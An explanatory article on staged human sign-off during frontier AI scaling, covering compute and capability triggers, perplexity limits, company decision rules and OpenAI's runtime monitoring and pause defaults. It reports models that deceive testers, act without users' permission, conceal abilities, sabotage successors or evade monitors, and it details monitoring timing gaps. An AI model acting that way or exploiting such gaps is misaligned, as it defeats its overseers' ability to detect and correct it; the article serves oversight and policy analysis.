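# Staged human sign-off during AI capability scaling and its costs

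## What a capability checkpoint is and what it is for

A capability checkpoint is a predetermined point in an AI model's development at which the developer stops until people have reviewed the system. The stop may apply to training, internal use, or release. It ends with a sign-off, the recorded decision of a named person or body that the next step may begin. Companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, have published plans with such stops since 2023, at first as voluntary policies. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set out principles for a law on the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

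### Where a stop can go

Developers build a frontier model in stages. After collecting and cleaning the data, they begin pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data from billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which they reward the model for succeeding at tasks such as writing a working program. Post-training needs less computation than pretraining but a lot of human labour, and developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. They then add other software, such as filters and web search tools, some of which lets the model act as an agent that plans and carries out long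 tasks. Internal deployment means using the model inside the company, including for research on the next model. Release to customers or the public is a separate step, followed by monitoring and updates.

A developer can put a checkpoint before pretraining, partway through it, between pretraining and RL, before staff start using the model, or before release. The timing affects what evidence reviewers have. Before pretraining, there is no model to test, so they have only a forecast of what it will be able to do. The timing also affects which risks a checkpoint can guard against. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) separated deployment risks, which come from people using a model, from containment risks, which come from merely having one. Containment risks include theft of the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the model escaping during internal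 use. A review just before release comes too late for containment risks, because by then the model has existed for some time and staff may have been working with it.

OpenAI's policy has a similar division, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. A model that reaches OpenAI's "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI means to release it. Stops inside a company are also the hardest for outsiders to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out internally deployed systems as something the public and policymakers know little about.

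In practice the stages overlap. Developers often improve a released model by further fine-tuning, without a new round of pretraining, so its abilities can grow with no obvious point at which to stop. In 2023, Anthropic responded by scheduling tests after set periods of time as well as after set amounts of training.

### One pass through the loop

Anthropic's 2023 policy has since been replaced, but it is still a useful example because it describes a complete checkpoint. The developer trains the model to a set point, in this case a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms). Testers then look for warning signs of a capability threshold, a defined level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. They can start with a quick test, such as a multiple-choice test, and run slower ones only if the model does well.

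Much of the work goes into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may fail a test of weapons knowledge that it could otherwise pass. A half-trained model has not yet had the later fine-tuning that would bring out its skills, so Anthropic planned to do some fine-tuning partway through training just to make the tests informative.

Anthropic did not intend to halt for every round of tests. It set them to trip below the level of ability it was worried about, and reckoned that this margin would let training run on safely while the testers worked. The halt came when a test tripped. (A stricter design would stop first and test afterwards.) People then had to decide what the result meant, and Anthropic fixed its response in advance:

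- If the containment measures for the next level of risk were ready, it would make sure they were active and carry on training.
- If they were not, it would pause and examine whether the test had been too sensitive. Where that was the explanation, staff would write new tests and amend the policy before training resumed.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until the company had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
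- If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and convene senior people, including the chief executive, to decide whether to delete them.

Another rule required Anthropic to stop deploying a model to new customers, and to check existing uses for serious risks, if later work showed that testers had underestimated the model's capabilities.

The threshold test measures what the model could do without its safeguards, so new safeguards need a separate test. Before deployment, experts attack the product as users would encounter it, with safeguards in place, and try to get seriously dangerous help from it. For models at the next level, Anthropic expected this testing to take at least many dozens of hours per topic. A model could therefore "fail" the threshold test and still be deployed if the experts got no such help.

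METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives an example of how the outcome can differ by stage. Suppose a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer cannot prevent users from getting that help, it must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If the developer can prevent that but cannot protect the weights from theft, it should secure them as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until its security improves.

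### Why stop early

The case for checkpoints is that some AI failures could be impossible to repair, so developers can't safely release a system and fix it later, as most software firms do. METR described systems able to acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. Such a system might grow to millions of copies and become impractical to shut down if even a few people supported it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds a less visible failure, sabotage by a model that its own developer uses. AI companies use their own models heavily, and such a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence people use to judge their safety. Anthropic is concerned about sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe, and it observes that such sabotage would generally have gone unnoticed.

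Both failures require a capable system. A weak model with the same bad tendency does little harm, and its developer can retrain it or switch it off. It is also easier to test. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a misaligned model two levels above the models of that time might be aware enough to conceal its abilities in some tests. The aim is therefore to find faults early, while developers can still correct them and rely on the test results.

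This reasoning assumes that faults, or early signs of them, appear while a system is still weak, which may not be true. A model can look harmless only because it lacks the skill to do harm, in which case a clean result is little evidence that its stronger successor is safe. Some faults may also first appear at a level where a single mistake is irreversible. METR acknowledged that the science of such tests was very new, and that there was no guarantee anyone could build measures that reliably catch early warnings without constant false alarms. Early stops improve the chance of catching a fault in time, but how much depends on the tests.

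### Moratoriums, single approvals and drug trials

A checkpoint sets out beforehand how development can resume, whereas an open-ended moratorium halts development whatever the tests of a particular model show. Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic, argued for conditional pauses in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Hubinger welcomed the campaign for a pause as a way to build public support but complained that it had no coherent policy position. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prompted by the British government's interest in the subject, Anthropic argued that a pause with an exit is preferable because a developer that can resume once it has solved the safety problem has a strong incentive to solve it and can use its existing models for the work.

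METR hoped that such policies would suit both people who expected catastrophe and people who thought the worry premature, since development would halt if dangerous abilities appeared and continue if they did not. As METR said, how well this works depends on the quality of the tests. A month after publication, METR revised its page on the policies because some readers feared it would seem to present conditional stops as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate pause if the world could reliably achieve one. METR's staff held different views on pauses.

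The disagreement continued in November 2026, when Amodei asked for a slower pace of AI development but called stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* (2026). Representative Greg Casar replied that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

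A checkpoint works as a moratorium if nobody knows how to pass it, which could happen with the most capable models. For a model that could cause human extinction, or automate AI research and so hasten that danger, METR thought that adequate protection might require scientific advances that would take an unpredictable amount of time, and that a policy might then commit its developer to an indefinite pause.

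Approving an agent's individual actions is much narrower in scope than a checkpoint. An agent working on someone's computer may need a person's consent before it deletes a file or spends money, and the person judges only that act. At a checkpoint, people judge the model's abilities and whether the safeguards will hold across everything it may later do. They do this a few times in a model's life, with days or weeks for each review, whereas a busy agent can request approval all day. Neither check replaces the other. A person who approves commands one at a time can easily miss a plan spread over hundreds of innocent-looking steps, and signing off on a model does not block a particular harmful command months later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents that work with much less human oversight or assistance than earlier systems, which makes reviewing the model beforehand more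 important.

The phases of drug trials are a closer comparison. A company gives a new compound to a small group of people, then to more patients, then to a large trial population, and the results at each step have to justify the wider exposure that follows. Checkpoints use the same logic but differ from drug trials in several ways. A model changes between checkpoints, while a compound stays the same from phase to phase, so reviewers cannot simply carry old results forward. Keeping a model in storage does not make it harmless, as it would a drug, because the model can be stolen. A model may also behave differently because it is being tested, which a drug does not. Finally, a drug company needs approval from a regulator, while the early AI policies left the decision with the developer.

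Anthropic based its AI levels on an analogy with the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It said the analogy is imperfect because the higher AI levels describe systems that nobody has built, while even the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens. The company would therefore have to act on parts of its policy before it could specify the rest.

### Where the idea came from

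Anthropic published the first of these policies on 19 September 2023. It credited METR, then called ARC Evals, which had been advising several organisations on what it named responsible scaling policies, and the researcher Paul Christiano, who had contributed much of the thinking. A week later METR published its own account, in which it asked each developer to state which abilities would make further scaling unsafe, what protections it needed, how it would test, what it would do if the protections fell short, and how others could check that it was keeping its commitments. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Matteo Pistillo (2025) calls the core of this approach "evaluation-gated scaling", meaning that growth in capability has to wait for test results.

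OpenAI published a framework that December. Sixteen companies promised to publish their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By March 2025, twelve developers had done so, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing when METR compiled its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

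Some policies lacked conditions for halting development or deployment. In December 2025 METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies and for halting deployment in nine, up from seven and eight in its March 2025 edition. Only six had both. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found commitments too vague to predict what a company would do. Its median score was a third of the 54% that a developer could reach by adopting every leading practice its peers already used. By July 2026 several developers had published fuller versions, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still judged them to have "weak teeth", in part because they sometimes left unclear who had the authority to decide.

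### Time, error and rivals

Vagueness is convenient for a developer because a real stop takes money and, most obviously, time. Serious tests are slow even when they find nothing, and if they find a dangerous capability, the safeguards for it may still have to be developed. Anthropic committed in 2023 to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause in training.

A second drawback of human sign-off is that reviewers can misjudge a model. They may hold back a harmless model because of a false alarm, or approve a dangerous one because the tests revealed too little of what it could do.

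The third cost is falling behind rivals that do not stop. METR foresaw this in 2023 and suggested an exception. A developer that judged its competitors' scaling unacceptably dangerous, and had tried everything else, might in some circumstances continue if it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and gave up its unconditional promise to pause when safeguards lagged behind. It now argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it concedes that this has not yet happened. It kept a narrower promise to delay a highly capable model for as long as it believes it has a significant lead and the case for safety is not yet strong.

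## When to stop: compute steps, capability thresholds and fixed intervals

How often a developer incurs these costs depends on the trigger, the rule for when to stop and check. The trigger usually starts tests, as in Anthropic's 2023 policy, and the results can then halt training or release. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes in its comparison of company policies, lets developers define the trigger by time, training compute, stage of development or user access, among other things.

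### Compute steps

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied tests to effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft of December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can track it daily during training, although the adjustment for better algorithms is an estimate.

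To see how far apart these rules put the tests, suppose that effective compute grows by a factor g each year. After t years it has grown by g to the power t, and the next test falls due when that equals the step, k. Solving for t gives:

years between stops = ln(k) / ln(g)

The growth factor g combines hardware and algorithms. If each year a developer used five times as much computation and its algorithms needed only a third as much for the same result, g would be 15. For Anthropic's step of k = 4, the gap would then be 1.39 / 2.71 = 0.51 years, or about six months. If g were 30, the gap would be about five months. These growth rates are assumptions chosen to show how the formula behaves.

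| Step | Gap if g = 15 | Gap if g = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
| 4 times (Anthropic, 2023) | 6.1 months | 4.9 months |
| 6 times (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 7.9 months | 6.3 months |

Doubling the yearly growth in compute brings the stops only about a fifth closer together, because the formula uses logarithms. The size of the compute step matters more, since reducing it from fourfold to twofold cuts the time between stops in half.

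The formula assumes smooth growth, but compute rises in jumps, one training run at a time. A run that lasts 100 days at constant speed and ends at 10 times the last model's compute would reach Anthropic's fourfold step on day 40. The next step, at 16 times, is beyond the end of the run, so the last 60 days have no check. OpenAI's doubling rule would require tests on days 20, 40 and 80. DeepMind's sixfold rule would require one on day 60, so in this run the loosest rule leaves a shorter unchecked period at the end than Anthropic's does. A developer can avoid such gaps by fitting the checks to the planned run and adding one at the end, but a compute step alone does not require this.

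All three companies have since moved away from these rules. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold that its existing safeguards do not cover. Version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework calls for a risk assessment when the company first deploys a new frontier model externally, and again when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Anthropic kept its fourfold step the longest, through version 2.2 of its policy, but the 2026 rewrite relies on periodic risk reports instead. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leaders, still uses the fourfold step. Naver, a South Korean company, had a sixfold rule in the policy METR compared, with compute as a stand-in for performance.

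### Fixed intervals and new models

Fixed intervals are meant to catch capability gains from fine-tuning, which compute steps miss. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment once six months' worth of these gains had accumulated. It measured them by time because the company had no metric for their effect. Microsoft committed to a quick assessment at least every six months, and Naver to a quarterly assessment.

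Testing at fixed intervals requires no theory of what makes a model better, but it allows more growth between tests as progress speeds up. At g = 15, effective compute grows by a factor of 3.9 in six months, close to Anthropic's step, and at g = 30 it grows by a factor of 5.5. Fixed test dates also aren't tied to training schedules, so the 100-day run above could begin and end between two six-monthly tests.

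Tying the stop to each new model solves that problem, and it's now the most common arrangement among the largest developers. OpenAI's version covers every frontier model it plans to release. It also covers agents used only inside the company, if they substantially advance the frontier, and changes to how an existing model is deployed, such as publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it. A smaller model distilled from a larger one is covered if its abilities are unexpectedly strong. If OpenAI forecasts a severe risk arising before release, it will pick a suitable checkpoint during development. Microsoft runs its quick assessment during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment.

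Rules that use words such as "substantial", "meaningful" and "material" are weak because the developer decides whether an update is big enough to count, and a series of small updates may never qualify. A rule that starts from external deployment can also miss a model that the company does not release. California's SB 53 partly covers this case by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers do not have to stop work when a summary is due, though.

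### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes the ability a developer is looking for when it checks a model at a compute step, a set date or a launch. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it compared in December 2025. Developers usually derive them from a threat model, which describes a plausible route from an ability to serious harm.

OpenAI's "High" level means a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while "Critical" means a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or new agent without human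 intervention. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for its Astra model.

DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe damage, then defines each Critical Capability Level as the smallest set of abilities the model would need to cause it. The levels cover misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. A model reaches the first level for weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add to expected harm "at severe scale". No test score directly measures this, so DeepMind also set up early-warning evaluations. Each has an alert threshold, set to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

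METR's template turns a description of a dangerous ability into a test. Testers look for tasks that any system with that ability should manage, then try to show that the model can't do them. They must make a serious attempt to get the model to succeed, as an attacker who had stolen the weights might. For weapons, they might ask people without expertise to perform harmless laboratory tasks, some with the model's help and some without. If the model fails at one of the required tasks, it very likely lacks the dangerous ability, but success shows only that testers can't rule the ability out.

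Under the template, that is enough to require safeguards, or a halt until they are ready. Before scaling up a leading model, the developer must also write a safety case arguing that the next round of training will not take it past a threshold without the necessary safeguards. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Under a rule that halts training only when a test result triggers it, missing or poor tests favour the developer.

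Numerical thresholds are easier to apply but less informative about danger. Magic, a developer of coding models, promised to put a full set of dangerous-capability tests in place once a model exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, presumes that a model is safe if it scores lower on relevant benchmarks than another organisation's model that testers have definitively placed below the threshold. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds, which it considers more flexible while understanding of these risks is still developing. That flexibility makes it harder for an outsider to establish that a company has crossed its own threshold.

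### The safety margin

Anthropic designed its 2023 tests to trigger below the level of capability that worried it. The margin has to cover at least the growth expected before the next test plus the error in eliciting the model's capabilities.

The two parts of the margin multiply when measured in effective compute. Suppose a developer tests at every fourfold increase, and its testers believe that better prompts and tools could add as much ability as a threefold increase in compute. The alarm must then be set at a twelfth of the compute at which the developer expects danger. If training continues during the tests, the margin must be wider. METR's template gives a developer four weeks from the start of an evaluation to confirm that its security is adequate. In the 100-day run, a model whose tests began on day 40 would go from 4 to 6.8 times its predecessor's compute in that time. This further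 factor of 1.7 lowers the alarm to about a twentieth of the compute at which the developer expects danger. The template limits this growth by forbidding training beyond what the approved safety case allows.

To use such a margin, a developer needs to know roughly how ability rises with compute. METR asks for scaling laws, curves fitted to the scores of earlier models, which let the developer forecast how much more training would take a model past the threshold. Elicitation error is harder to estimate because it depends partly on techniques nobody has invented yet. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It tests a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Microsoft scales up its effort to match the resources a plausible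 attacker could have.

A wide margin can cause a long halt over a model that is probably harmless. At g = 15, an alarm set at a twelfth of the dangerous level goes off about eleven months before that level is reached, and the developer has to stop then if the safeguards aren't ready. A thinner margin saves time only if the forecasts are good.

### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based on what pretraining achieves. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity as a measure that developers could share. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word. To calculate perplexity, testers run the model on N tokens of text that it did not see in training and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next:

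log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(p) over all N tokens

Researchers also call this quantity the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better.

The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for its newest models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and less than 2.2. Pachocki associates these small numerical changes with large differences in ability. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year when it moved to a model at about 0.76, and groundbreaking results then followed one after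 another. Pachocki expects more such capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One candidate is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters noted that the proposal does not settle what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* set out a broader version in which developers would show that they had adequate safeguards before each successive threshold, using perplexity alongside other evaluations. The first threshold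 would concern monitorability.

One advantage of perplexity over compute is that the loss falls when a better algorithm gets more out of the same chips, so nobody has to estimate how much the algorithm contributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who preferred perplexity for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Developers can also measure perplexity before RL begins. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

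Comparing companies is difficult, however, because developers use different test texts and split words into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. A developer that splits the passage into 1,300 tokens would report a loss of 0.90 per token, while one that splits it into 1,700 would report 0.69, which is inside the range that worries Pachocki. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, and a shared test text would remove the one caused by different texts. Pachocki thinks developers can find comparable measures if they are willing to be transparent.

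The more serious objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining, and RL can make a model far more capable while barely changing the base model's loss. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to OpenAI.

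| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was much more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, are close together on OpenAI's graph.

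According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki had already acknowledged this gap, and also that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. Perplexity also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, but the level of that floor is unknown. Near it, progress will appear to slow even as each small gain brings a larger leap in ability, so evenly spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability from one limit to the next.

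Kaplan also worries that developers would have a reason to manipulate any number that constrained them. A cap on pretraining could also push them towards more RL, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue unintended goals. Anthropic's automated tests give this concern some support, since misalignment scores fell as the pretrained models grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. However, Kaplan warned against reading too much into the decline because larger models are also better at recognising tests.

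Kaplan would combine several measures instead of relying on one loss limit. These include benchmarks taken after RL, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, embedded evaluators, and a waiting period before a company uses a frontier model to build the next one. The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests, since Pachocki also wanted "other measurements" beside perplexity. Perplexity is probably most useful for starting tests early, before RL begins. The table is strong evidence against using it alone to decide which models are safe to release.

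### Where triggers fail

Triggers based on total training compute can also miss models. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, many of them much less, so a trigger fixed at that figure would have missed most of them.

The software around a model can affect its capabilities as much as training does. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an agent can work out unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. Measures of training compute or perplexity could not have detected this difference, because the weights were the same. A company that tested Astra only with the standard software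 would have underestimated its score by more than 37 percentage points through weak elicitation.

ARC-AGI-3 also shows how suddenly scores can rise. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score among frontier models, at 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% on the standard software less than six weeks later. Nearly all of that rise would fit between two tests held six months apart. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a dangerous ability, but scores on a weapons or hacking test could rise just as suddenly. Reviewers can learn little from a score near zero about how soon it will rise, which is why METR's template has testers look at easier prerequisite tasks as well.

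Progress may speed up. OpenAI's loss curve steepened sharply in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. The spacing formula and the safety margin are both based on past growth rates, so if growth jumps, a developer can follow its rules and still test too late.

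Once models can do nearly everything on a test, it can no longer show that they lack a dangerous ability. METR's template lists a reference score of 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that once separated strong models from weak ones. On a set of questions about laboratory protocols, o1-preview scored 73.1%, against 79% for human experts. When a test becomes too easy, the developer has to find harder tasks or assume that the model has crossed the threshold. Finding harder tasks takes time, and the model may be finished before they are ready.

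Finally, a developer can change its own thresholds. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the new version no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. METR's list of the threats each policy covers supports this. OpenAI's policy covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, while DeepMind's still includes harmful manipulation. Fortune also reported criticism of OpenAI for reserving the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

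Some revision of thresholds is unavoidable, because tests improve and early thresholds were often guesses. A company may also find a threshold hardest to keep just as its model reaches it, when the losses from stopping become real. METR's template has a committee approve changes at least two weeks before they take effect, with a public record of each change and the reasons for it. Outsiders would then at least know that a threshold had changed, though the template lets the developer choose who sits on the committee.

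## Who reviews the evidence and who can say no

A developer sets its own thresholds and chooses most of the people who judge its models. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the safety advisers, hears their advice and decides. Outside reviewers gained much more access to the evidence in 2026, but their role is still to advise and publish.

### The evidence file

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two documents that start a review. One, the Capabilities Report, contains the results of the automated tests that every covered model takes before deployment, with notes on anything that should affect how reviewers read them. It goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. SAG can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory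 study run by an outside body. SAG also considers how sound the tests were, and the scores don't bind it.

If a model has crossed a threshold, SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the model could cause severe harm in the proposed use, matches each to safeguards, gives evidence of how well they work and assesses the remaining risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To show that safeguards would stop a malicious user, staff might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even under attack, or that monitoring would catch the user in time. For a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, they might instead argue that it can't carry out long tasks alone, or that it has no access to the systems it would need to do damage. The report also covers security, because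 refusals are little help once someone has stolen the weights.

A developer can cancel a release because of alignment test results alone. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and had pushed ahead with tasks without users' permission. The details come from a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

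Anthropic's risk reports cover several models at once. For each type of risk, the company sets out what its models can do, how they behave, what safeguards it has and how large the overall risk is. The August 2026 report covered events up to 15 July. Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*) thought that delay long at the current pace of development. METR (2026) considers periodic reviews of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than reviews of a single model at its public launch. As with the triggers for tests, each kind of review misses some models, so the two work best together.

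### Who decides at each company

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to deploy and whether to accept the remaining risk. The same leadership appoints SAG's members to renewable one-year terms and picks the chair. OpenAI states that SAG cannot "filibuster", meaning that leadership can decide without it, so advisers who object or want more time cannot delay a release. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Under the first version of the framework, in 2023, the board could reverse them, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendation, and can report suspected breaches.

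The framework also requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses a model with High cyber ability internally on a large scale, and safeguards during the development of a Critical model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) added a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI says these decisions "may be reviewed" with SAG, which doesn't commit it to consulting SAG every time.

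OpenAI (2026) also has a Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet Californian and European law. OpenAI applies it to its externally deployed models, and to internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. Much of the review of internal work therefore depends on the company's voluntary policy.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied until February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, made the decision. Before going ahead with a deployment, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they did not need either body's consent. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of the company's directors. Under the newer system of risk reports, it can request an external review.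 It had not done so for the August report, and Mowshowitz urged it to request one next time.

**Google DeepMind.** When a model reaches an alert threshold, company councils review and approve the response plan. They may include DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The need for a council's approval makes this a stronger check on paper than SAG's. However, the framework lists these councils only as examples, so an outsider can't tell in advance which one will decide, and all of them belong to the company. Version 3.0 of the framework, published in September 2025, extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its critical levels for machine-learning research.

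METR found conditions for halting both development and deployment in six policies, including those of all three companies. None of the three gave an outsider the power to enforce those conditions. A board can usually replace a chief executive who ignores its concerns, but that is a drastic step to take over one model.

### What happens when nobody decides

A decision rule also needs a default for when people are absent, undecided or late. Either work proceeds unless someone objects, or it stays stopped until someone approves. At OpenAI, leadership must approve a release, so the model stays unreleased if they do nothing. They can go ahead without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) if it doesn't act.

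OpenAI's framework is strictest about Critical abilities, where it calls for the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company writes that standard and judges when it has met it. This became a practical matter in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level for the first time.

Training runs need a faster rule because they continue through nights and weekends. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described one that falls between the two defaults. It works as follows:

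1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computation.
2. The investigators examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can see, looking for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system brings the activity to light.
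3. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams with a top-priority alert.
4. If those teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Work continues while people investigate, but if they are still unsure after half an hour, that counts in favour of stopping. An engineer doesn't need to prove that the model has done something wrong, which could take days. The weakness is that if the alert and the teams' investigation each take the full 30 minutes, a model could act for an hour after the system first detected a possible problem.

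Suppose the system raises 1,000 top-priority alerts, of which 20 are real, and staff fail to resolve 100 of them in time. If real alerts are as common among those 100 as among the rest, two of them are real. Letting unresolved activity continue by default would allow two breaches, while pausing it would interrupt 98 harmless jobs. Pausing is therefore the better default if a breach does more than 49 times as much harm as a needless interruption, which is almost certainly true for a model that can break into well-defended computer systems. The case for pausing is probably even stronger in practice, because staff can dismiss the obvious false alarms first, which leaves a higher share of real alerts among the unresolved.

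Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI requires the monitoring for RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models, even when nothing goes wrong.

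OpenAI later made parts of the response automatic. Guidelines from September call for a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the measures OpenAI described in November also stop work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and research jobs can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 30-minute limit is still needed because automatic stops protect less well against an engineer who acknowledges the alert and lets the run continue than against one who is asleep or away.

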